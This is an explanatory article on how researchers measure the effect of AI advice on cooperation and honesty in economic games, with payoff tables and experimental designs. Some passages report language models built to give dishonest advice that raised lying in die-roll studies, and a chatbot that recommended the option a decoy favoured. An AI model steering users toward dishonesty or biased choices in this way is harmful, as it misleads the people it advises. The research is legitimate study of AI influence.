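# Measuring how AI advice changes human cooperation with economic games

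## The games, the payments and the advisor

People now ask AI systems for advice about choices in which their own gain conflicts with someone else's, such as how much of a windfall to give away or whether to pay into a shared fund. Researchers use economic games to study whether this advice changes what people do. An economic game is a short task with fixed rules in which a participant's choice determines how much money they and other people receive. In the basic experiment, some participants consult an AI system before they choose and others choose without advice. The researchers then compare how much the two groups keep, give or contribute.

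*Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) describes such games as a gold standard for measuring prosocial behaviour, meaning actions that benefit others, usually with some sacrifice by the person acting, and points to examples in studies of trust from the 1950s. Researchers have only recently used the games to test AI advice. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), which reports one such experiment with 1,283 people, describes the evidence on whether AI can raise cooperation as mixed. Differences between the games may explain some of the conflicting results. A participant who gives more after talking to a chatbot may have become more generous, or may only have made a better guess about what other people will do. The game's payoffs determine which of these explanations is possible.

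### Advisor, player and delegate

*Bad machines corrupt good morals*, by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, distinguishes four roles in which machines can influence ethical behaviour: role model, advisor, partner and delegate. A role model influences people who watch it and copy what it does. An advisor recommends or discusses a choice that the human then makes. A partner, or player, plays the game with the human, and its own move affects what the human earns. A delegate makes the choice for the human.

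The same words from an AI can have different effects depending on whether it is a counterpart, an advisor or a delegate. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), most participants played a repeated two-person game against the chatbot GPT-5.2, and some of them could chat with it first. If such a chatbot proposes that both sides cooperate, the human learns something about its next move. An advisor has no next move, so the same proposal from an advisor can only influence the participant through their values, understanding of the rules, or beliefs about a third person. If the AI is a delegate and picks the amount, a change in giving may show nothing about the human beyond the decision to delegate. An experiment on advice therefore gives the AI no payoff of its own and leaves the final choice to the participant.

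### Why experimenters pay for the choice

After a conversation with an AI, participants in this field's studies usually make a choice that determines how much money they, a partner or a charity receive. Economists call this an incentivised choice. A researcher could instead ask people how much they would give. The main argument for using real money, set out by Thielmann and colleagues, is that anyone can claim on a questionnaire to be generous, but participants in a paid game must give up money to look more generous than they are. Payment also gives people a reason to read the instructions.

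The argument is stronger for advice. Someone who has just heard a chatbot praise sharing can agree with it without giving up any money, so a change in what people say afterwards is weak evidence of a change in what they would do. People's opinions of advice can also differ from its effect on their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred an AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money.

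The sums are often small. Babin and Chauhan (2024), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, paid a fixed $1 plus up to $1.50, with each token worth one cent and only one of three games, drawn at random, paid out. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, each participant decided how much of a £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. If one of the roughly 450 participants won, the expected stake was around 22 pence each. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, offered more. Participants could earn up to 40 dollars, pounds or euros in one game, again with one task drawn at random for payment, and they earned 12 on average.

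*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 runs of the trust game, with more than 23,000 participants, and found that paying by lottery significantly affects how much people send. This does not by itself distort comparisons between groups within one experiment, because they normally all face the same payment rule. But it does make it risky to compare levels of giving across experiments.

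### Why chance decides who gets advice

Suppose a survey showed that people who consult a chatbot about donations give less than people who do not. The chatbot might have persuaded them to give less, or people who already wanted to keep the money might have consulted it to find a reason to do so.

Random assignment removes this ambiguity. Each participant has two potential choices, the amount Y(1) they would give after advice and the amount Y(0) they would give without it. The effect of advice on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both amounts. If chance alone decides who receives advice, the advised and unadvised groups, called arms, do not differ systematically in generosity, income or anything else that came before the experiment. The unadvised arm's average is then a fair estimate of what the advised arm would have given on average without advice, so the difference between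 the two averages estimates the average effect of advice.

This reasoning fails when people choose their own advisor. In part of Babin and Chauhan's experiment, participants chose before each game between advice from a person who had just played and advice written by a chatbot. This is a good way to learn which source people prefer. But if those who chose the human then cooperate more, the cause may be the human's advice or the kind of person who chooses it.

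Even a randomised comparison measures only the average effect of advice. If advice leads half the participants to give 20 tokens more and the other half to give 20 fewer, its average effect is zero.

### The dictator game

The dictator game has one active player. The dictator receives an endowment of e tokens and passes any amount g, from 0 to e, to a recipient who has no move. The payoffs are:

- dictator: e − g
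- recipient: g

A dictator who cares only about their own money gives nothing. The dictator doesn't need to predict anyone else's behaviour, and Thielmann and colleagues note that the game is formally equivalent to a one-person decision problem. This makes it the cleanest of the games for measuring willingness to give with no prospect of return. It also makes self-interested advice trivial, because an AI advisor that aims only to maximise its user's earnings recommends giving nothing.

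In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, as Thielmann and colleagues report it, dictators give about 30% of the endowment on average. That average doesn't describe a typical dictator, because around a third keep everything, a third give something less than half, and a third give half or more. An advisor could change the average by persuading some who keep everything to give a little, or by persuading some who split equally to give less, and these would be different kinds of influence.

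The average also depends on the set-up. People give substantially less when they have earned the endowment through effort than when it is a windfall. According to FORRT's *Dictator games* entry, part of an online atlas of replications and reanalyses, Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's data in 2014 and found the results robust, with the important exception that giving falls when the dictator may also take money from the recipient. Adding that option may change what counts as a decent choice, and an advisor who mentions what other people might do in the same position could plausibly change it too.

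The £97 donation choice is a dictator game with a charity as the recipient. Thielmann and colleagues consider this version closer to everyday donating, but the 30% figure may not apply to it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) used the payoffs below in *AI Advice and Cooperation*. They are in points, each worth £0.10, and the participant's payoff comes first in each cell.

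| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **You defect** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

The order of the payments makes the game a dilemma. Defecting against a cooperator pays the most (7), followed by mutual cooperation (5), mutual defection (2) and cooperating with a defector (1). A player who defects earns 7 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays more whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, they earn 2 each, although they could have earned 5 each by cooperating.

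A player who wants only money does better by defecting, whatever they believe the other player will do. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating then earns 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p on average, and defecting earns 7p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 5p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more on average, and this difference grows as the other player becomes more likely to cooperate.

Yet about half of people cooperate. Aharon and colleagues use a benchmark of 50.6%, which Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini measured in 2016 in a single-round game with the same payoffs. Charness and colleagues concluded that the rate depends on how much surplus cooperation creates, so the benchmark applies to these payoffs and not to prisoner's dilemmas in general. A starting rate near 50% is useful for testing advice because cooperation has room to rise or fall.

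### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups and to graded choices. Each of N players holds ω tokens and contributes some number x of them to a common fund. In the notation of *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, player i earns

π_i = ω − x_i + β(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N)

The marginal per-capita return, β, is the amount a player gets back from each token he or she contributes. When β is below 1, a player loses 1 − β on each token contributed, so a self-interested player contributes nothing. Each token still raises the group's total earnings if Nβ is above 1, so the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything. Both conditions hold in the standard version of the game, which experimenters call linear because each token adds the same amount to the fund's payout.

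A two-player case that Babin and Chauhan used shows how this works. Each player has 100 tokens. Whatever they transfer to the fund grows by 50%, and they split the fund equally. One transferred token becomes 1.5 tokens and each player receives half of that, so the marginal per-capita return is 0.75. The extreme choices give these payoffs, again with the participant's own first:

| | Other gives 0 | Other gives 100 |
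|---|---|---|
| **You give 0** | 100, 100 | 175, 75 |
| **You give 100** | 75, 175 | 150, 150 |

If a user asks an AI system how to play and it considers only the user's earnings, it recommends giving nothing. Giving nothing earns the user 175 tokens instead of 150 if the partner gives everything, and 100 instead of 75 if the partner gives nothing. Giving everything therefore costs the user 25 tokens either way. In Babin and Chauhan's experiment that was 25 cents, or about 8 cents in expectation, since only one game in three paid out.

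If the system counts both players' earnings equally, it recommends 100, because each transferred token adds half a token to the joint total. Many users probably fall somewhere between these positions. Let w be the weight a user places on the other player's tokens relative to their own. Transferring a token costs the user 0.25 and gives the other player 0.75, so the user should contribute everything if 0.75w > 0.25, or w is above one third. An advisor without information about w therefore cannot determine whether "contribute" is good advice for a particular user.

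People usually contribute between a third and a half of their endowment. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) combined 27 studies covering 711 groups. The average contribution was 37.7%, according to *Aging and wisdom*, a later review of how economic decisions change with age. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined 71 studies and found an average of 40%, with averages in individual treatments ranging from 11% to 74%.

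A modest part of that spread is associated with differences in the marginal per-capita return. In Fiala and Suetens's data, contributions are 3 to 4.5 percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in the return, depending on which treatments are included. The mean return was 0.46, and only 12 of 122 treatments had a return of 0.7 or more, so the 0.75 in the two-player example is unusually high. Extrapolating from their estimates suggests contributions of around half the endowment at that return, but this figure is rough because they excluded two-player groups.

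Zelmer found that communication between players, stable groups and positive framing also raise contributions. Unequal endowments and experienced participants lower them, and so does asking people beforehand what they expect others to do. An AI conversation can easily both describe giving favourably and get the user thinking about what the others will do. On Zelmer's evidence, the first could raise contributions and the second could lower them.

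Contributions also tend to fall as a game is repeated. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* describes an experiment in which people played 27 public goods games in succession. They contributed 6.53 tokens on average in the first game, 1.64 by the ninth and 1.07 in the last. The median player had stopped contributing by the third game, though about a fifth of participants were still giving something at the end. The effect of advice in a single round is therefore measured against a much higher baseline than its effect in a tenth round.

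### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, the selfish choice depends on what a player expects others to do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma and the linear public goods game, where it is the same whatever the player expects. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In Babin and Chauhan's version, two players each choose Blue or Yellow. Yellow always pays 50 tokens, while Blue pays 100 if the other player also chooses Blue and nothing otherwise.

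This game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which each player makes a definite choice and neither can earn more by switching alone. Switching alone lowers a player's earnings from 100 to 50 if both had chosen Blue, and from 50 to 0 if both had chosen Yellow. If p is again the probability that the other player cooperates, Blue earns 100p on average and Yellow earns 50. A player who cares only about money and does not mind risk should therefore choose Blue whenever p is greater than one half.

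An advisor serving only its user can therefore recommend cooperation without any altruistic motive, if it expects the other player to cooperate. Both players prefer the outcome in which both choose Blue, and the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will choose. Babin and Chauhan class the stag hunt, public goods and dictator games as social dilemmas and treat all three as measures of prosocial behaviour. Thielmann and colleagues are stricter and require a game that measures prosocial behaviour to contain some conflict of interest between the players. The stag hunt may not meet that standard, because nobody gains by exploiting a partner who chose Blue.

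### The trust game

The trust game has two stages. A sender, often called the trustor, receives an endowment and transfers some part x of it. The experimenter multiplies the transfer, usually by three. The receiver, or trustee, then returns any amount y. In the version that Kovacs and colleagues used, both players start with 10 units of currency, so the payoffs are:

- sender: 10 − x + y
- receiver: 10 + 3x − y

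Self-interested players reason backwards from the last move. Once the sender has moved, the receiver gains nothing by returning money, so she returns none (y = 0). The sender foresees this and sends nothing. Both finish with 10 units, although sending everything would have given them 40 to share instead of 20.

In practice, senders send 50% and receivers return 37% on average, according to Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, which Kovacs and colleagues cite. Their own 7,236 participants, in samples representative of six countries, sent 60% and returned 34% of what they held. When the experimenter triples the transfer, a sender profits if the receiver returns more than a third of each extra unit received. The usual return rates are just above a third, so on average a sender roughly breaks even. An AI system that reasons backwards from the last move recommends sending nothing. One that relies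 on data about how people behave has little reason, on earnings alone, to recommend either sending or keeping, but it might still warn a cautious user that some receivers return nothing.

Sending alone is also a poor measure of trust. Kovacs and colleagues compared it with expected returns, attitudes to risk and many personal characteristics. The best single correlate was how much the same person gave in a dictator game, which explained 13% of the variation in sending. So part of what looks like trust is simply giving, made more attractive because the amount sent is tripled.

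In a 2004 experiment, James Cox separated hope of a return from other motives for sending money by including a treatment in which the receiver could not return anything. Senders gave less in that treatment, and the difference measures how much sending depends on hope of a return. For *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues repeated the design online with participants in the United States. FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity* entry lists the outcome as mixed, with one finding replicated and a second not.

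### The collective risk game

The collective risk game is a public goods game with a threshold. Møller and colleagues presented it as a flood that a group can prevent. In each of five rounds, five players receive 10 tokens apiece and contribute between 0 and 10, which they do not get back. If the contributions total at least 30, an average of six per player, the group prevents the flood and everyone keeps their remaining tokens. If the total falls short, there is an 80% chance that everyone loses their remaining tokens from that round and a 20% chance that they keep them.

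A player who contributes g therefore earns 10 − g if the group reaches 30. If the group falls short, the player's expected payoff is 0.2 × (10 − g).

If everyone gives 6, each player keeps 4. A player who gives 5 instead lowers the total to 29 and has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 5 = 1. Giving nothing has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and giving 7 leaves only 3. No player can gain by changing their contribution alone, so everyone giving 6 is an equilibrium.

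If everyone gives 0, each player can expect to earn 2. One player acting alone can add at most 10 tokens, which is short of 30, and every token added only reduces what that player keeps if the group gets lucky, so everyone giving 0 is also an equilibrium. With the same game and the same selfish motives, players earn 4 each in one equilibrium and an expected 2 in the other. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* makes the general point that in threshold games, a large enough reward can sustain contributions even in a single round, although players may disagree about how much each of them should give.

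The best selfish choice depends on what the other four contribute between them:

- 30 or more: give nothing, since the group is safe anyway.
- From 23 to 29: give exactly what is missing, since 10 minus a gap of at most 7 leaves at least 3, and giving nothing brings an expected 2.
- Exactly 22: either give 8 or give nothing; both are worth 2.
- Fewer than 22: give nothing, since filling the gap costs more than it saves.

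These figures assume that players value a sure token and an expected token equally. A player who dislikes risk would fill somewhat larger gaps. The list also allows free riding, because contributions of 8, 8, 8, 6 and 0 add up to 30 and form an equilibrium too. The player who gives nothing keeps all 10 tokens, and none of the others can do better by giving less.

So an AI advisor that only maximizes its user's payoff will often recommend contributing 6 in this game, but will always recommend zero in the linear public goods game. The averages from Zelmer and from Fiala and Suetens also don't show what behaviour is normal in this game, since both collections contain only linear games.

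### Generosity, cooperation and coordination

Generosity means giving something up so that someone else has more. Cooperation means choosing the action that benefits a group or partner more than the self-interested action does, usually at a cost or a risk to oneself. Coordination means settling on the same equilibrium when several are possible. In the dictator game, a dictator who gives is generous but has nothing to coordinate. In the stag hunt, two players who choose Blue have cooperated and coordinated, though they may not care about each other.

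Even among choices that call for generosity, the games require different values of the weight w. In the two-player public goods game, a person contributes if they value a stranger's token at more than a third of their own. The threshold is also one third in the prisoner's dilemma above when the partner is as likely to cooperate as not, because cooperating loses the participant 1.5 points on average and gives the partner 4.5. In the dictator game, the recipient gains only what the giver loses, so someone who merely adds up weighted tokens gives nothing unless w exceeds 1. Most dictators do give, so something else must influence them, perhaps a sense that an even split is fair. A participant with the same concern for others can thus contribute everything in one game and keep everything in another, and advice that doesn't change choices in the dictator game could still change them in games where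 the other player gains more than the giver loses.

A selfish player in a linear public goods game can ignore what others do, but many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to contribute more. Kovacs and colleagues measured conditional cooperation by asking participants how much they would put in for each possible average contribution of the other three players, from 0 to 10, and taking the slope of the answers. An advisor that tells a conditional cooperator "most people contribute" can therefore raise that person's contribution by changing what they expect of others, without making them any kinder.

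*The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* makes a similar distinction between the two roles in the trust game. The sender can exploit the receiver by keeping everything, and must also act without knowing what the receiver will do. The receiver can respond to what the sender has done. Advice about how reliable strangers are is therefore relevant almost entirely to the sender's choice.

Researchers can help tell these explanations apart by asking participants about their beliefs. Babin and Chauhan paid participants 5 tokens for correctly naming the most common choice, and Aharon and colleagues asked what participants expected of the other player. Both studies asked after the choice, which avoids the drop in contributions that Zelmer found when participants are asked first. Researchers can also give the same people several games, as Thielmann and colleagues recommend, because a choice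 usually has more than one motive. If advice raises contributions in a stag hunt and a collective risk game but doesn't change giving in a dictator game, better coordination is the more likely explanation.

In the collective risk game, researchers can also check whether the contributions helped the group. If the other four players have put in 24 tokens, a fifth player's 6 tokens bring the fund to the required 30 and save the group from an 80% risk of losing everything. Tokens beyond the thirtieth help nobody, and neither do tokens paid into a fund that falls short. If a chatbot persuaded all five players to give 9 tokens instead of 6, the average contribution would rise by half, but each player would be left with 1 token instead of 4.

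## Designing the advice and the comparison groups

In an experiment on AI advice, the advice is the treatment, and "participants received AI advice" is too vague to describe it. The experimenter must decide whether to tell the AI which choice to promote, whether participants read a fixed text or hold a live chat, and whether everyone gets advice or only those who ask. The experimenter must also decide whether to tell participants the source, whether to give advice once or repeatedly, and whether to give it before any choice or after a provisional one. Each decision changes what the experiment measures, as does the choice of comparison group, because the effect of advice is always a difference from some other condition.

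### Advice from earlier players

Economists studied advice in games well before chatbots existed, with people who had just played as the advisers. In *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2000), pairs of students played a game once and then handed over to a new pair. Each departing player left advice for a successor and received a payment equal to half the successor's earnings, which gave them a reason to advise well.

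In Schotter and Sopher's game, the battle of the sexes, two players each choose 1 or 2 and earn nothing unless they match. If they match on 1, one player earns 150 and the other earns 50, and if they match on 2, the payoffs are reversed. In the main version, players saw their predecessor's advice and the full history of earlier choices. After 52 generations, Schotter and Sopher branched off two further versions. One kept the advice but showed only the previous generation's choices, and the other kept the history but removed the advice. Players matched more than half the time with both advice and full history, about as often with advice and the shortened history, and less than a third of the time with history alone.

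Two players tossing coins would match half the time, so the unadvised players did worse than chance, probably because many held out for their own preferred outcome. The design separates advice from information about past behaviour, whereas a chatbot combines the two when it tells a user that most people contribute. Its weakness is that each version was a single chain, in which every pair's behaviour could depend on the pair before. The 66 generations without advice therefore provide much less evidence than 66 independent observations would.

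Advice doesn't always raise cooperation. *Trust and trustworthiness in games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2006) found that advice led senders in the trust game to send less and receivers to return more.

The most useful of these experiments for AI advice is the public goods game in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice* (Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra, 2006), which had 317 participants in New Zealand, the United States and India. Groups of five played ten rounds, with 10 tokens per player per round and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. Some groups received no advice. In the private arm, each player read one predecessor's advice alone. In the public arm, all five players received a sheet with the advice of all five predecessors. In the common-knowledge arm, the experimenter also read that sheet aloud. The table gives average contributions as a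 percentage of the endowment.

| Arm | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 63.3 | 35.5 | 50.4 |
| Private | 67.8 | 24.1 | 47.8 |
| Public | 64.5 | 9.1 | 37.5 |
| Common knowledge | 75 | 46.1 | 64.4 |

Only common-knowledge advice raised contributions significantly above the no-advice level. Private advice, which is the closest of the three to consulting a chatbot alone, made no detectable difference overall. This makes sense if many players are conditional cooperators. A player who reads "give 10" in private learns little about what the other four will do, but when the advice is read aloud to the whole group, everyone knows that the others have heard it too. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) found the same pattern in the minimum effort game, a pure coordination game. Players coordinated best when the advice was public and common knowledge. An experiment on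 AI advice therefore has to control whether the other players also get advice and whether participants know this.

The players wrote the advice themselves, so the arms differed in what the advice said as well as how it was delivered. Close to 60% of advisors in the common-knowledge arm recommended contributing everything, while nearly 40% in the public arm recommended contributing nothing. To hold the text constant, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave the same five messages to eight new groups and also read them aloud to four of those groups. The four groups that heard the messages contributed 64.5%, and the others contributed 51.5%. Reading aloud accounted for 13 points, about half of the 27-point gap in the main experiment. The stronger advice probably explains much of the rest.

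An advisor's incentives also depend on how many people listen. With a return of 0.4, if you persuade only your own successor to contribute a token, that successor loses 0.6 tokens. If you persuade all five players to contribute one each, each player gains 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1 token. An advisor who wants listeners to earn more should therefore recommend keeping the tokens when advising one player and contributing them when advising the whole group. Many advisors in the public arm evidently didn't reason this way, but the distinction also applies to a chatbot that advises one player or all of them.

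The comparison with no advice is flawed because only players in the advised groups predicted the others' contributions before they began. They did this twice, for money in most sessions. Zelmer found that such questions go with lower contributions, so the comparison may understate the effect of the advice. The safest comparisons in this experiment are between the advised arms.

### A model design from research on honesty

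*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) best shows how to arrange the comparison groups for AI advice, although it measures honesty rather than cooperation. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of 1 paid £0.50, a report of 6 paid £3, and one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports average 3.5, so a higher group average indicates lying. Lies took money from the experimenters rather than from another participant, so the results don't transfer directly to games in which selfishness hurts a partner.

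Leib and colleagues first recruited 367 people to write advice. Some would earn £3 if a reader reported the true roll, and others if a reader reported a six, although the researchers tested only four texts on readers for these payments. The advice had to be at least 50 words long and could not mention the advisor's own stake. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on the human texts to produce honest and dishonest advice. They dropped texts of more than 100 words and had two coders check a random 100 from each of the four categories (honest and dishonest, human and AI) for coherence and clear advice. From the texts that passed, they drew 20 per category.

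A separate group of 1,817 people then rolled the die, with about 200 in each of nine arms. Eight arms covered every combination of honest or dishonest advice, human or AI text, and disclosed or hidden source. Participants in the ninth received no advice. In the hidden-source arms, participants learned only that there was a 50% chance an AI had written the text.

Without advice, the average reported die roll was 3.99. With dishonest AI advice whose source was hidden, it was 4.60. Leib and colleagues describe this as a 15% increase, but the excess over the honest average of 3.5 more than doubled, from 0.49 to 1.10. The share of sixes rose from 21% to 32%, while honest reporting would be expected to produce 17%. Dishonest human advice raised the average almost as much, to 4.59. Disclosing that an AI had written the advice did not weaken its effect (4.62). Of the 803 participants in the hidden-source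 groups who guessed who had written their advice, 401 were right.

Honest AI advice left the average report almost unchanged at 4.01, and Leib and colleagues conclude that it doesn't increase honesty. But it could have removed more than half of the lying without the experiment detecting it, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.28 to 0.31 and total over-reporting without advice was only 0.49.

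Participants who read dishonest advice also rated over-reporting as more common and more justifiable than those who read honest advice. But they gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, and Leib and colleagues note that people may have lied first and adjusted their opinions afterwards.

*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the experiment that comes closer to measuring cooperation. Its 1,572 participants rolled dice in pairs. The first player reported a number, then the second saw it and reported their own. Both earned money only if the numbers matched, with higher matches paying more, so a first player who overstated their roll also gave their partner a chance to earn more. Only first players received advice, some of it written by GPT-2, an older model. Their reports averaged 4.22 both without advice and after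 honest AI advice, and 4.99 after dishonest AI advice.

Both language models are long out of date. Neither version allowed conversation, and the researchers trained both models on the human advice, so the AI and human texts were likely to be similar. The near-identical effects are therefore poor evidence about how a current chatbot compares with a person. Later researchers can still reuse the arrangement of the arms.

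### What each comparison isolates

The table shows how much the average report differed in several comparisons between Leib and colleagues' nine arms. All figures refer to dishonest advice unless stated otherwise. The figure in the fourth row comes from adding their regression estimates.

| Comparison | What differs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, no advice (source hidden) | Everything about receiving advice | 0.61 |
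| Dishonest AI advice, honest AI advice (source hidden) | The direction of the advice | 0.59 |
| AI text, human text (source hidden) | The wording | 0.01 |
| AI text, human text (source disclosed) | The wording and the known source | Under 0.03 |
| AI text with source disclosed, hidden | What readers know about the source | 0.02 |

Comparing people who receive advice with people who receive none measures the total effect of the advice, which is usually what a policymaker wants to know. That effect includes anything that comes with the advice, such as extra time to think or a reminder that the choice has a moral side. Honest AI advice left reports unchanged, so merely reading a text about the decision can't explain why reports rose after dishonest advice.

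Comparing AI advice with human advice instead tests whether the AI is a better or worse advisor than the person it might replace. When participants know the source, the result reflects both the advice itself and how they feel about taking advice from a machine. It is also easy to read too much into a small difference. In the hidden-source arms, the confidence interval for the difference between human and AI text extends almost 0.3 in either direction, nearly half the total effect.

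To isolate the effect of the stated source, an experimenter needs to show the same text under different labels. Telling half the readers that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did would deceive one of the groups, which experimental economists generally avoid. Leib and colleagues instead showed each text to some readers with its true source and to others with the statement, also true, that a person and an AI were equally likely to have written it. This weakens the contrast, because readers in the second group already knew an AI might have written the text. For a stronger contrast, an experimenter could draw texts from two pools, one mostly human and one mostly AI, and tell readers the true proportions. Any text that appeared in both pools would then have two very different labels, both accurate.

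None of these comparisons separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of understanding the game better. In the two-player public goods game where each contributed token returns 0.75 to the contributor, a participant who has misread the rules may contribute because they think it earns them more. If a chatbot works through the payoffs and the participant then contributes nothing, the advice has corrected a mistake without making them more selfish. A comparison group can read a neutral explanation of the rules, similar in length to the advice, that gives the same help with the arithmetic but no recommendation. The difference between that group and the advised group comes closer to measuring persuasion alone. Comprehension questions also help, and Leib and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the same one twice, but a participant can pass a quiz without working out which choice earns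 more.

### Directed or undirected, text or chat

Leib and colleagues' main arms use directed advice, meaning that the advisors were paid to promote a particular report. Testing directed advice shows how far a company or a malicious actor could move people's choices. It provides little evidence about what happens when someone asks an ordinary chatbot for help, because the chatbot may recommend something else or refuse to take a side. Babin and Chauhan tested undirected advice, as did *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. If undirected advice has no average effect, it may be unpersuasive, may recommend what people would have done anyway, or may push different people in opposite directions. Experimenters need to record what the advisor recommended to each participant to begin to distinguish these explanations.

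Advice can favor one choice even when advisors aren't told to do so. Leib and colleagues paid another 207 advisors whatever their readers earned, without telling them which report to promote. Their advice raised reports about as much as the dishonest advice had, although the increase fell just short of significance for AI text with a hidden source (p = 0.066). An AI system's training may similarly bias its advice in a way that nobody in the experiment chose.

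With a fixed text, the experimenter knows exactly what participants read, and only a fixed text can appear unchanged under two labels. But with just one text per arm, an unusually good or bad phrase could produce the whole result, so using 20 texts per category is better. A fixed text also can't answer questions or objections, so a study that uses fixed texts can't measure the effect of a conversation.

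In a live chat, each participant partly creates the treatment. A chatbot may endorse keeping the money only because the user has already said they want to. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the average effect of having a conversation, but comparisons between conversations that went differently can still be biased.

### Access and exposure

Offering people a chatbot is a different treatment from showing them its advice. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, tested both in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four arms, the first of which had no AI. In the second, participants could choose to consult a chatbot called Pip, built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. In the third, they were shown Pip's advice, and in the fourth, Pip asked questions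 to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

The choices were hypothetical and concerned well-known biases, not cooperation. In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better one was available for free. The sunk-cost bias is the extra share who kept the booked room when they had already paid a large, non-refundable sum. Outcome bias is the extra share who abandoned a statistically better taxi route after one unlucky trip. The decoy effect is the drop in the share choosing a cheap magazine subscription when a third, clearly inferior offer was added. The table gives the size of each bias in percentage points, calculated from BIT's regression estimates.

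| Bias | No AI | On request | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Showing participants the advice significantly reduced the first two biases and increased the third. In the decoy task, Pip sometimes explained the decoy effect correctly and then recommended the option that the decoy made attractive. Letting participants request advice moved choices in the same directions but by less, and it had no significant effect on sunk-cost or outcome bias. A researcher who tested only the on-request version might have concluded that AI advice hardly affects these two biases.

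Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. If a chatbot affects only the people who open it, then

effect of offering access = share who consult it × average effect on those who do.

If 30% of participants consult a chatbot and it leads them to give 10 tokens more on average, offering it raises average giving by only 3 tokens. The 3-token increase is the effect of making the chatbot available, and the 10-token increase is the effect of the advice on those who consult it. Neither necessarily predicts what would happen if everyone received the advice, because people who ask may be more uncertain, or more eager for an excuse, than people who don't. This difference could matter a great deal in a game about sharing money, since the most selfish participants may see no need for advice.

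The reflective arm shows the value of an active comparison group. Its participants took about as long as those in the shown arm (a median of 9 minutes 48 seconds against 9 minutes 49) and used the same model, but didn't receive direct answers. Their sunk-cost and outcome biases were much closer to those of people with no AI. This suggests that the improvement in the shown arm came more from Pip's answers than from the extra time or the act of chatting. On a pair of moral dilemmas about a runaway train, however, only the reflective arm gave significantly more consistent answers.

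BIT's account is unclear about the "shown" treatment. In one description, Pip's advice appeared by default, but in another, participants had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer. These are different experiences, and someone repeating the experiment would have to choose between them.

Compulsory exposure also led more people to drop out. In the no-AI arm 94% finished, compared with 83% with access on request, 70% in the shown arm and 65% in the reflective arm. Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but only the finishers' answers counted, and 42% of finishers in the no-AI arm had used a language model before, compared with 50% in the reflective arm. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, dropout could substantially shrink or even reverse some of the results. An experimenter can limit the problem by giving the comparison group a task of similar length,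 so that impatient people leave every arm at about the same rate.

### When and how often advice arrives

Giving advice once, before a single choice, makes for the simplest comparison, but the first choice may not predict later ones. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' private arm, players contributed more than unadvised players in round 1 (67.8% against 63.3%) and less by round 10 (24.1% against 35.5%). Both gaps may be noise, but a one-round experiment would have suggested the opposite effect from a ten-round one. BIT found no significant difference between arms in two follow-up tasks without Pip, so even the large effect on sunk costs didn't visibly carry over to a new problem.

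Advising participants repeatedly lets an experiment measure the effect of sustained use, but it complicates the treatment. From the second round on, an advisor can respond to what the user and the other players have done, and the user can judge whether the earlier advice worked. The effect of the fifth piece of advice therefore depends on the first four. To isolate that effect, the experimenter would have to randomise again before the fifth round, withdrawing the advice from some participants and continuing it for others.

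An experimenter can also ask for a provisional choice, give the advice, and then let the participant revise, which shows how far each person moved. If someone first plans to give 20 tokens, hears a recommendation of 50 and finally gives 35, they have moved (35 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.5, or half the way to the advice. This measure works only if the recommendation is a number that differs from the first choice. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied the same approach to beliefs, collecting predictions of the group's contributions before and after the advice.

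When participants choose both before and after seeing the advice, their first choice can affect their second. They may stick to a choice because they have already stated it, which would make the advice look weak. They may also take the invitation to revise as a hint that they should, which is a demand effect. Some would change their minds on a second look even without advice. A comparison group that chooses twice without advice shows how much people revise anyway, but not what they would have done if they had consulted the AI before forming a view. To measure that, researchers need to give some participants the advice before they make any choice.

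## Advisors told to promote cooperation or selfishness

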